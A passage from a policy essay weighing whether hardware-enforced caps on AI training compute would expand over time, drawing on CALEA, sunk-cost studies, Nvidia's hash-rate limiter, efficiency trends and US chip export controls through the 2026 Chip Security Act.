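The terms that define what a cap counts can still be vague. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later uses the same amount to improve it. If the law counts this as one model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which exceeds the cap, but if it counts two models, both are legal. A flexHEG device would add the two stages together, but someone has to decide whether that is the right total. A regulator with the power to define "training" could make the cap stricter or looser without changing the number.

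The number is also arbitrary. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a rule against executing murderers with an IQ of 70 or below. Courts could apply it easily, but someone could ask why a person who scores 70 should live when a person who scores 71 may die. Lawmakers might then move the line a point at a time, much as judges might have moved a vaguer line.

Someone could argue in the same way that a training run just under the cap is almost as dangerous as one just over it, so the cap should be slightly lower. It would be equally reasonable to argue for a slightly higher cap, because a run just over the cap is almost as safe as one just under it. No principle favours 10²⁷ over a slightly higher or lower cap, so the direction of any change will depend on who wants it and how many votes or signatures they need.

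Arbitrary numbers can last if they are hard to change. Nothing makes 18 special as a voting age, but it is in the US Constitution, so a majority who wanted a slightly higher age would need an amendment. Rizzo and Whitman think rare exceptions can also protect a number. Americans under 18 can ask for legal independence from their parents in unusual circumstances, which makes 18 seem less arbitrary as the age of adulthood. A cap could similarly allow a larger run if the developer proved that it was safe, although each exception might be used to argue for the next.

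### How a wiretap law reached the internet

Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a regulator extended a control without another vote by legislators. Police could once tap a telephone by finding the copper wires that ran into the house, as the D.C. Circuit recounts in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Digital equipment made this harder, so in 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to build networks that officials could tap. CALEA did not expand police wiretapping powers, which came from other laws.

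Congress exempted "information services", such as e-mail storage, and a House report said that internet service providers were "not subject to CALEA". But one clause let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treat other providers of a "wire or electronic communication switching or transmission service" as carriers. To do so, the FCC had to find that the service was "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and that including the provider was in the public interest.

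The FCC had never used this clause when the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked it in March 2004 to apply CALEA to broadband and internet calls. The FCC agreed in August 2005. Some companies had argued that a service could not replace "a substantial portion" of the telephone system until many people used it. The FCC decided in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) that a service only had to replace one significant function of a single customer's telephone line. Broadband met this test because it replaced the dial-up internet access that people had used their telephone lines for in 1994, as did internet calling services that connected to ordinary telephones, which replaced the voice function.

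The FCC did not require broadband companies to make stored e-mail or hosted websites available for tapping. It also kept the exemption for private networks and did not cover businesses that bought broadband for their customers to use.

The American Council on Education and other groups challenged the order, pointing out that the FCC had classified broadband as an information service under another law that defined the term almost identically. In June 2006 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge 2–1. Courts at the time had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they preferred another, and in this case Congress had expressly left a gap in the law for the FCC to fill.

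Judge Edwards dissented. Information services by definition reach customers through telecommunications, so he thought regulating the telecommunications separately left nothing of the exemption. He said the FCC should ask Congress for a new law if it wanted more power. But even Edwards thought the clause could cover internet calls, which served the same purpose as telephone calls. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, complained that the ruling stretched a law written for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006", according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*.

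The challengers had also feared that the FCC would later extend its authority throughout private networks, including those of universities. The judges refused to consider this because the order exempted private networks, and anyone harmed by a later extension could sue when it happened. Opponents of the first extension therefore couldn't use a slippery slope argument in court until a later one happened.

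CALEA is good evidence that open wording makes a control easier to extend, but weaker evidence that the extension depended on the 1994 law. Without that wording, the Justice Department would have had to ask Congress for a new law, and Congress might well have agreed less than three years after the September 2001 attacks. A similar extension might now be harder to defend, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. But Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

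### The power to change a ruleset

People who accept a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP usually also accept that somebody has the authority to choose the number. Schauer treats objections to such authority as separate from slippery slope arguments. His example is a court that approves six-person juries and, in doing so, assumes it has the power to set jury size. Mayo replies that people mostly object to this power because they fear how the court will use it next, which makes the objection a kind of slippery slope argument. Mayo's view seems right for chips, where the authority to sign updates matters mainly because of what might be signed later.

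In some ways, the power to update a flexHEG ruleset is broader than the FCC's power under CALEA. The FCC had to persuade judges that an old law's wording covered a new service, while the signers could replace the old rule. The FCC took 17 months to answer the Justice Department's request, read thousands of pages of comments, and gave companies another 18 months to comply after its order took effect. With quarterly updates, a lower cap could reach every working chip in about three months.

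A law could slow the signers down by setting the cap itself and letting officials update only the security software, so that lowering the cap would need a new vote. It could also make the signers publish each update several months in advance and let chip owners challenge it before installation. Otherwise owners might have the same trouble as the universities, and a judge might not hear their case until the chips had already stopped a training run.

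Narrow powers go out of date, which is why Congress gave the FCC open-ended powers. Legislators could compromise by letting officials define technical terms but not lower the compute cap. Phrases such as "in the public interest" in a chip law would give critics reason to worry, since almost any later control could meet that test.

### Whether other governments would copy the control

So far, China seems to be avoiding tracked chips more than copying the policy. Its cyberspace regulator was already questioning Nvidia about back doors in 2025, when tracking was still only a proposal in Congress. When President Trump later said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy them, TRT World reported. But China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so it might have discouraged purchases even without the tracking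 proposal.

Governments friendly to the United States may resist too. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) report in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that France's AI Commission complained the 2023 US executive order would "contribute to reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". They expect that countries building their own AI industries, such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, may be reluctant to join a US-led global system.

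A government that distrusts an American mandate can refuse to buy the chips, but only if it has another supplier or is willing to fall behind. Otherwise, it might demand that the chips report to its own officials as well. Nvidia could no longer reply that such a feature was impossible. The lower cost would matter more than the precedent, since Nvidia would already have paid for the engineering to meet the American mandate. If one large market required tracking and another banned it, Nvidia would have to make different chips for each or stop selling in one of them.

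The control gets weaker when buyers leave. Suppose chips with an enforced cap would otherwise be used for 90% of the world's largest training runs, but the mandate drives a third of that work to other suppliers. The cap then covers only 60%. This should somewhat reassure someone who fears a single worldwide system of control, because such a system has become harder to build. As Vipra pointed out, though, the remaining customers would still be bound by the cap.

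Other governments could copy a rule much more easily than they could copy the hardware. California and New York reused the federal order's 10²⁶ threshold just by writing it into their laws, whereas a chip mandate requires power over chipmakers. The Incidental Economist quotes a passage in which Schauer says that people who make slippery slope claims should provide evidence for them. No government has imposed an enforced cap, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether others would copy one.

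### Steps that would need separate legal authority

If the law lets the signers choose the cap, they already have the power to lower it, so a critic who fears a lower cap doesn't need to argue much from precedent. Precedent matters more for steps beyond the signers' authority, and a compute cap would provide no legal route to some of those.

A law that limits how much computation goes into a model gives officials no authority to restrict computation based on its purpose, just as CALEA made networks easier to tap without authorising any new wiretaps. Politicians could cite the cap when asking for that authority, but they would still have to win a vote.

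Whether officials could extend the cap to home computers depends on how the law is worded. If it lists particular chips, they would need a new law to add others. If it covers any product that can replace a substantial part of an AI chip's work, they might be able to add gaming cards without new legislation, much as the FCC extended a telephone wiretapping law to broadband.

Officials might also want to use the mechanism for other purposes, such as asking a manufacturer to shut down a criminal suspect's chips. American law is unclear on whether they could force a company to help. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone, but paid someone else to break into the phone before a court had heard the dispute. Bernabei and colleagues say this left the legal question unresolved. Neither side in the debate about chips can therefore be confident about what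 the courts would allow.

A court ruling in favour of the cap could itself become a precedent. Its reach would depend heavily on the judges' reasons, so critics should care about those reasons even if they lose. A ruling based on the government's power to set conditions on exports would do little for a government that wanted to license computers at home, while one based on the danger computation can pose to the public might help it a great deal.

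No American ruling or law could impose the cap on other countries. That would take an agreement between states, which can take many years to reach. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to the speech that began serious talks. It took another four years to negotiate the founding treaty of the International Atomic Energy Agency and bring it into force.

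## Whether money already spent creates pressure for new uses

Chipmakers and governments would have spent years and a lot of money on the hardware before an international cap took effect. A critic may fear that this unrecoverable investment would lead them to look for new uses for the hardware.

That fear could rest on any of three claims. Officials might make the mistake of using the hardware more just because they had already paid for it. They might sensibly use it for another worthwhile purpose because doing so would cost little extra. Or the agencies and contractors that ran it might lobby for expansion because they would gain from it, whether or not anyone else would.

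### Throwing good money after bad

Money you can't recover should not affect your decision. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether people follow this rule by selling theatre season tickets at one of three randomly assigned prices. People who paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, while those who got $2 or $7 off used 3.32 and 3.29. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. Each group had fewer than 20 people.

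Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine running an airline with a $10 million project to build a plane that radar couldn't detect. With 90% of the work done, a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would still spend the last 10% of the money. When the airline had not yet spent anything, only 10 of 60 would put $1 million into such a plane. Some of the first group may have wanted to finish what they had started, so the money already spent may not explain the whole gap. When the airline was somebody else's, 64% would still finish the plane, down from 85%. An official who inherits a chip programme might therefore also find it hard to abandon.

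Experiments with real money have given conflicting results. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had 268 people earn a 10% chance of winning $10 by counting letters in blocks of text, then offered to swap it for a 20% chance. Refusing made no sense, but 23% refused. Only 7% refused among 197 people who got the worse lottery without doing any work, so the effort seems to have made people more reluctant to swap. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that the more people had invested in a project, the less likely they were to continue it. They did find the usual sunk cost effect when the choices were hypothetical, which is a reason for caution about the imaginary airline.

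Replications of older work are also mixed. In a 1976 experiment by Staw, business students put more money into a failing choice when they felt responsible for it. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the experiment, one with mixed results and one that failed. Arkes and Blumer think people keep spending because they don't want to look wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's later studies with 659 participants and found support for this explanation in two of them, with smaller effects than in the originals.

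The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from company takeovers. In some deals, the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so stock market movements can change the price after both sides have committed. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, found that companies that ended up paying more were less likely to sell the acquired business later. A rise in the price from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the rate of later sales by 8–9%. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who made the purchase was still in charge. Officials who approved a compute cap may likewise defend it more stubbornly than their successors, but many of them would have left by the time anyone proposed a new use.

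These studies also bear more on whether officials would keep a control than on whether they would expand it. The theatre-goers used their tickets to see plays and the students finished their imaginary plane, but neither group found a new purpose for what it had bought. If officials make the same mistake with a cap, they will probably keep running it after it has stopped being useful.

The sunk cost mistake can even prevent expansion. In another of Arkes and Blumer's questions, students imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's better press for $10,000. Of those told the company had just bought new delivery trucks, 77% would buy the press, compared with 53% of those told it had just bought a different press. A government that had just paid for location checks might similarly be reluctant to replace them with flexHEG devices.

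Supporters of a project can also exploit the difficulty of stopping it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed. He expected to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" by the time they challenged the licence. His plan could have worked even if everyone reasoned correctly, since finishing a nearly complete plant may be the cheapest way to get more electricity.

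### Using spare capacity

In the 1880s, Thomas Edison's lamp factory had spare capacity because he couldn't sell enough lamps. Arkes and Blumer describe how he increased production by 25%, which added only 2% to the cost. If the factory had been making 100 lamps at $1 each, the next 25 would have cost $2 in total, or 8 cents each. Edison could sell them in Europe for much less than $1 and still make money. He considered only the cost of making more lamps, and wasn't trying to justify what he had spent on the factory.

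Officials can reason about a control in the same way, but a new control can impose costs on people who never agreed to it, whereas Edison's extra lamps went to willing buyers. Suppose an agency's inspectors have time to check 500 small data centres. The checks would add $1 million to the agency's budget and do $3 million of good, so they look worthwhile to the agency. But if each data centre has to spend $10,000 preparing, the total cost is $6 million, twice the benefit.

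### Nuclear monitors that warn of tsunamis

New uses are not always harmful. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations built to detect nuclear explosions. According to CTBTO's *Northern Sumatra Earthquake and the Subsequent Tsunami on 26 December 2004* (2005), 78 stations picked up the earthquake within seconds to minutes. But the first automatic list of events to include it reached member governments about two hours later, too late to warn the nearest coasts.

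In March 2005, after a tsunami had killed more than 200,000 people, the member states agreed to release current data for tsunami warnings. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, they had spent years in almost fruitless talks about using the data for science and disaster relief. In 2002 they had released only old data, to a British earthquake research centre. The stations had been collecting suitable data for years, so the money already spent and the spare capacity had not been enough to bring about the new use without the disaster.

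Early on, CTBTO was sending data from 30 stations to five warning centres. By February 2024, 21 centres in 20 countries had signed agreements, according to CTBTO's *Seismic shift*. The organisation says its data can arrive up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources, and that it contributed to rapid alerts after Japan's 2011 earthquake.

Few people object to this, because a tsunami warning doesn't restrict anyone. The member states also decided on it openly, so it doesn't fit Koops's definition of function creep as an imperceptible change. Letting chip owners use a flexHEG device's records to find faulty chips would be a similar reuse. A critic of compute caps therefore has to object to particular new uses rather than treat every new use as a sign of abuse.

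### A limit that Nvidia dropped

Nvidia removed a limit on its own graphics cards despite the money it had already spent on it. During the shortage of 2020–21, cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards meant for video games. Miners earn coins by having processors make enormous numbers of guesses, and Nvidia's limiter, called Lite Hash Rate, slowed this work. It began on one model, the RTX 3060, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. Nvidia launched more models with the limiter in May 2021 and eventually covered every card in the series except the top model, the RTX 3090, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs*.

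Nvidia added the limiter to more cards, but its purpose stayed the same. It never worked very well. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia accidentally released drivers (the software that runs a card) without it. Miners also found other ways around it.

In October 2022, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* reported that the latest driver had dropped the limiter altogether. A test in PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed this when one card's mining speed rose from 75 million to more than 103 million guesses a second.

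Nvidia's release notes didn't mention the change, so outsiders had to guess the reason. On 15 September, the major cryptocurrency Ethereum had switched to a system that doesn't use mining. TechPowerUp thought Nvidia was trying to clear unsold cards. PC Gamer found this implausible because mining had been barely profitable for much of the year. Either way, Nvidia no longer had a good reason to keep the limit.

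The case shows that a company can abandon a control soon after expanding its use, but isn't a strong test of the effect of sunk investment. The limiter probably cost little compared with the cards, and no agency or contractor depended on it for income. Nvidia could also remove it alone with a software update, whereas removing a compute cap might take the agreement of several governments, and some people's jobs would depend on keeping the cap.

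### People who gain from expansion

More responsibilities can bring an agency more staff and a larger budget, and can bring its contractors more sales. Both would have the same reason to expand the system if it had cost nothing to build, so they can want expansion without making a mistake about sunk costs.

These groups can win even when expansion does more harm than good. Suppose a new rule makes 5,000 small chip owners spend $20,000 each on audits, or $100 million in total, and three auditing firms each make $10 million in profit. If the audits achieve nothing else, the rule does more harm than good. But each firm has 500 times as much at stake as each owner, so the firms are more likely to hire lobbyists.

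A first step can also weaken opposition to the next one. Volokh suggests that if gun registration is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, leaving fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. Similarly, a compute cap might leave fewer companies planning enormous training runs, so fewer would have a reason to fight a lower cap. The remaining companies would still have far more money than an auditing firm, so auditors would probably find it easier to get the rules extended to small users than to get the cap lowered.

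Even a harmless new use can make a control harder to abolish. Tsunami centres that rely on the test-ban network have a reason to defend the network's budget. If chip owners came to rely on a signing body for security fixes, some might oppose closing it even if they disliked the cap.

### Where the money for a compute cap would go

Under the export-market bargain CNAS proposed, chip companies would do most of the development without public money. They would probably pass much of the cost on to customers.

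Nobody sells a flexHEG device yet, so its cost per chip is a guess. If it added 1–2% to the price of a $30,000 chip, which the designers consider acceptable, it would cost $300 to $600. The owner would then have little reason to demand new uses just to justify the expense.

The system would also need people to run it. CNAS expects someone to track who owns the chips and, where necessary, to inspect them.

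The amount of inspection depends on the hardware. A tamper-evident chip shows lasting signs of interference, but someone has to visit and look for them. A tamper-proof chip would need fewer visits but is harder to build. Ansari argues that tamper-evident chips are good enough and compares the approach to international nuclear inspections. Using them might save money on chips, but it would require a permanent inspectorate. Critics who fear that the inspectorate would try to expand therefore have a reason to prefer tamper-proof chips, even if they cost more.

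Some companies already do similar work. Nvidia runs a fleet-tracking service, cloud companies keep billing records, and Google, according to CNAS, remotely checks whether anyone has compromised the chips in its own data centres. The rules would therefore restrict many of the firms best placed to sell verification, so those firms have mixed interests. Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches, but it might gain from a verification requirement that smaller chipmakers found harder to meet.

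### Chips wear out faster than agencies

Most of the money needed to keep a cap going for 20 years would not yet be spent when the cap begins, because AI chips stay useful for frontier training for only a few years. Manufacturers would have to keep building the mechanism into new chips, and customers would have to keep paying for it. If they stopped, the cap would weaken as owners replaced their old chips. With steady sales and a four-year working life, half the chips in use would lack the mechanism after two years, and all of them after four.

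The need to replace old chips slows expansion to new uses only if someone has to decide each time whether to keep the mechanism. If a law requires it in every new chip, manufacturers will keep including it until legislators repeal the law. Legislators could instead make the requirement expire every four years unless they voted to renew it. They would have to vote well before each deadline, because chipmakers design their products years ahead. Supporters of a cap could reasonably object that it would reassure rival states less if it might soon expire.

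A signing body doesn't wear out in this way, because it can keep its staff and legal powers through every new generation of chips. The test-ban organisation was running monitoring stations in 2004 and was still signing new tsunami agreements 20 years later.

Critics should therefore worry less about money already spent on chips than about how the organisations that sign updates and inspect data centres are funded. The chips soon lose their value, and the officials who approved them move on, but these organisations could gain from expansion for decades. A signing body with a fixed budget would have less reason to cover more chips than one paid a fee for each licence. Legislators could also keep the decision about which chips to cover away from anyone paid to inspect them.

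## Whether a compute cap must widen to keep working

Even an agency with nothing to gain from expansion would want more powers if developers kept getting around the cap. Vipra described this kind of slippery slope when American commentators responded to evasion of export controls by calling for controls inside the chips. A compute cap may be especially prone to it, because it can stop working even if everyone obeys it.

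### Why opponents of a law may vote to enforce it

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, Volokh gives the example of a country where marijuana is legal. Some voters want to ban it but enforce the ban lightly, while others want intrusive searches and strict penalties. Volokh assumes that any change needs 55% of the vote. A harshly enforced ban would get only 50%, but a lightly enforced one would get 60% and pass.

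Someone then proposes harsh enforcement again, and this time it passes with 60%. It gains the 20% of voters who never wanted a ban but think an ignored law is even worse, and loses the 10% who prefer a harsh ban to none but like the light one better. Repeal would get only 50%. If 14% of voters minded an ignored law that much and the other 6% preferred light enforcement, harsh enforcement would get 54% and fail.

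William Howard Taft, a former US president, opposed Prohibition before it became law because he thought it would be hard to enforce. As chief justice, he later upheld harsh enforcement methods, including warrantless wiretaps.

Volokh suggests several reasons people come to support enforcement. They dislike seeing others break the law and get away with it, and political leaders don't want to admit that a policy has failed. A ban can also change who does the banned thing. When marijuana is banned, for example, law-abiding dealers quit and criminals replace them, so voters have less sympathy for dealers.

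All of this could happen with a compute cap. The developers who broke it would be the least scrupulous, and companies that obeyed would lose business to them. A company that had lobbied against the cap might then lobby for tougher inspections of its competitors. Rival states would have a similar reason to want more inspections of each other.

But a widely ignored law can also lose support. Americans repealed Prohibition in 1933, after less than 14 years. Volokh's model applies only if enough people would rather enforce a law they dislike than let others ignore it.

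### How far a cap would have to fall

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a cap that starts at C must fall to C/gⁿ after n years to keep the same limit on capability.

The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip-year is the work one chip does in a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after three years (FLOP) | H100 chip-years to reach it | H100s needed for a three-month run |
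|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 300 | 1,200 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 37 | 150 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² | 2 | 8 |

The chip counts assume that training uses 40% of an H100's maximum speed, which is about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one chip does about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Nvidia also advertises a maximum speed twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers in certain calculations. Training with 8-bit numbers can be up to twice as fast, which could cut the chip counts by up to half, and newer chips would reduce them further.

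At a threefold gain, the cap would still affect only organisations with about a thousand chips or more, but at a sixteenfold gain it would restrict anyone with a single eight-chip server. An exemption for small clusters would have to shrink along with the cap, so for a critic who fears both a lower cap and wider coverage, the two risks are not independent.

### How fast training is getting more efficient

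The threefold rate is close to the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

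A sixfold gain is therefore slightly above the top of their range, and a sixteenfold gain, which means the computation needed halves every three months, is far above it. But their measure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as having a model practise on problems with checkable answers. It also leaves out the computation saved by training a small model on a larger model's answers. Someone catching up with an existing model may therefore cut the computation needed much faster than the developers who first built it. The sixteenfold row is best read as a stress test for that possibility.

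*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that small models have improved much more slowly than earlier work implied. That work implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and found that these accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. They estimated that other innovations added less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over an older design grows with the size of the training run.

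A gain of 100 times over 11 years is only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the cap would fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, or roughly 2,300 chip-years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is not small, so the cap might have to fall faster at first and then more slowly as the permitted runs shrank. But the experiments did not test training on a larger model's answers, which is especially useful for small models.

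The estimates vary too much to justify a fixed schedule of cuts, but they suggest that a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall, perhaps very quickly. At a threefold gain per year, a cap that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would reach the 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty in a little over four years. Someone who supported a cap of 10²⁶ but feared one of 10²⁴ would have reason to oppose the original cap, even if nobody wanted a stricter limit on capability.

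A government could instead try to slow the gains by restricting research into more efficient training, as MIRI's draft treaty would do. The cap could then stay higher for longer, but the government would be controlling what scientists may study as well as how people use chips.

### A cap that can stay where it is

A cap meant only to limit the scale of the largest training runs need not fall. It would let models improve through better methods but not through ever larger runs.

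At the pace Ansari reports, the computation used in frontier training grows about fourfold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective computation grows twelvefold. A cap fixed at today's level would leave only the threefold gain from methods. After three years, the largest permitted run would be equivalent to 27 times today's, compared with 1,728 times without a cap. The cap would slow development a great deal without anyone lowering it. It might also slow the search for better methods, since some of them show their advantage only in large runs.

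Such a cap could give governments more time to prepare, but it would not keep any particular capability out of reach forever. If its supporters later decided they needed to prevent a specific capability, they would have to start lowering the cap.

Legislators can reduce this risk by stating the purpose in the law. If the law bans training models capable of a certain kind of harm, officials will have to lower the cap as methods improve, but if it bans using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, they can leave the cap alone. A fixed minimum for the cap would hold officials to the second purpose, and supporters who wanted the first would probably object to the minimum before the law passed.

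### Uncovered chips and split training runs

Developers could also evade a cap by using chips that don't enforce it. At first, these would include chips sold before the cap began, chips from countries outside the agreement and graphics cards for home computers. If someone trained a dangerous model on these chips, governments would come under pressure to register old chips, inspect more buildings or require the mechanism in more products.

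A developer could also divide a training run among several clusters, each small enough for an exemption, and combine their results. Sixteen clusters of 500 H100s could together do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Slow connections between the clusters would waste some of that work, so the developer might need more clusters or more time. Reducing the exemption to 250 chips would not solve the problem, because 32 clusters could then do the same work.

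A better rule would count connected clusters as one. To apply it, officials would have to know which clusters exchange data and who controls them, so a rule about a few very large clusters could lead officials to monitor many ordinary ones.

Whether governments would go that far depends again on the purpose of the cap. If the cap is meant to keep the largest runs within a limit, a small amount of cheating may not matter much. But if it is meant to prevent a disaster that a single capable model could cause, even one hidden run may seem intolerable, and each one discovered will be an argument for wider coverage.

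### US chip controls since 2022

No government has enforced a compute cap, so American export controls are the nearest test. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. A year later, the department dropped the link-speed threshold and added one for performance relative to a chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed more slowly, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for that too.

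Nvidia could sell the redesigned chips legally. The government kept changing the rules because compliance no longer achieved what officials wanted. A capability cap would come under pressure for the same reason.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing worldwide. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. That summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's rated computing performance and exceeds both thresholds in the original 2022 rule.

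The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Some of the approved chips may not have arrived. Eastland reported that Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

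The revenue-sharing terms show why a control's stated purpose is not enough reason to trust it. Officials had justified the licences on national security grounds, then used them to raise money. The new use accompanied looser controls, but a government that issued operating licences would have the same bargaining power over chips that customers already owned.

Some Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips. The Commerce Department responded with a licence requirement that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch estimated the threshold at about 750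 H100 or H200 chips, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. That many H100s could do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year of training.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by dividing its capacity among several sites. Exporters must also be able to show how a data centre checks who owns its customers, so a rule about selling chips now requires them to investigate their customers' customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the government presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

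The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody was enforcing, and replaced it with narrower licences for particular countries and uses. The new rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if someone files a report. Officials are thus already using paperwork to distinguish between purposes, which the chips could not do.

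| Date | Step | Direction | Did an earlier control lead to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips sold to China | Wider | This began the series |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds | Wider | Largely: Nvidia had designed chips to fit the old ones |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing | Wider | Partly: chips were reaching China through other countries |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Wider | Largely: Nvidia had designed it to fit the 2023 thresholds |
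| May 2025 | Government drops worldwide licensing | Looser | Probably not: a new administration preferred another policy |
| Summer and December 2025 | H20, then H200 sales for a share of revenue | Looser | Only in part: the licences let the government set terms |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to data centres that rent to Chinese companies | Wider | Largely: renting avoided the limits on sales |

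These controls are good evidence for the enforcement-need slope, because several later rules addressed a particular way around an earlier one. But the government also loosened the controls substantially after three years of tightening. Companies could influence the government, too. Eastland reported that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed a bill to give American companies first claim on AI chips from the annual defence package. A compute cap agreed between rival states might be harder to loosen, because one president could not abandon it without risking the whole agreement.

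### How the Chip Security Act changed

Smuggling led more directly to the Chip Security Act. *Action Alert* (2026), by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites Financial Times reporting that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The indictment gave the bill "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), and a House committee approved it a week later.

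The bill would have had little purpose without export controls, which it exists to enforce. But its text became weaker as its support grew. The original version, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, dates from May 2025. Rehman quotes the committee's March 2026 version. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the defence bill. All the deadlines below run from the day the Act becomes law.

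| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanism due | 180 days | One year | One year, as far as an initial study recommends |
| What counts | Location verification for each product | Location signals, periodic audits or other methods | Location signals, audits, company attestations or other methods |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce may require them |
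| Study of further mechanisms due | One year | Two years | Two years |
| If Commerce finds one appropriate | It must require it | It may require it | It may require it |

The May 2025 version included much of the expansion that critics fear. Officials would have studied how to change the way smuggled chips functioned and how to check what work chips were doing. The Commerce Department could have added a mechanism to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate.

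The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, appears to strike out both of those subjects for study. The June 2026 version includes neither, and its objectives no longer include foreign policy in general. Like the original, it sets requirements only for chips sent to or transferred within other countries, whereas a compute cap would certainly have to cover chips in the United States too. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga said that the bill benefited from industry feedback, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

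The June version leaves some openings. It would still have officials study "any other method" they think appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. It also says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts a chip to certain places. That is weaker than a ban, though the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Another clause lets the Secretary require further mechanisms, so a later Secretary might argue that the Act allows requiring either one.

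The Act could also loosen some controls. The June version calls for the Commerce Department to consider relaxing export rules for products with security mechanisms. Supporters and critics should both take this into account, because a buyer in a newly restricted country might prefer a tracked chip to no chip.

The Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported that congressional leaders cleared a little-changed version of the Act for the final package in early December. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

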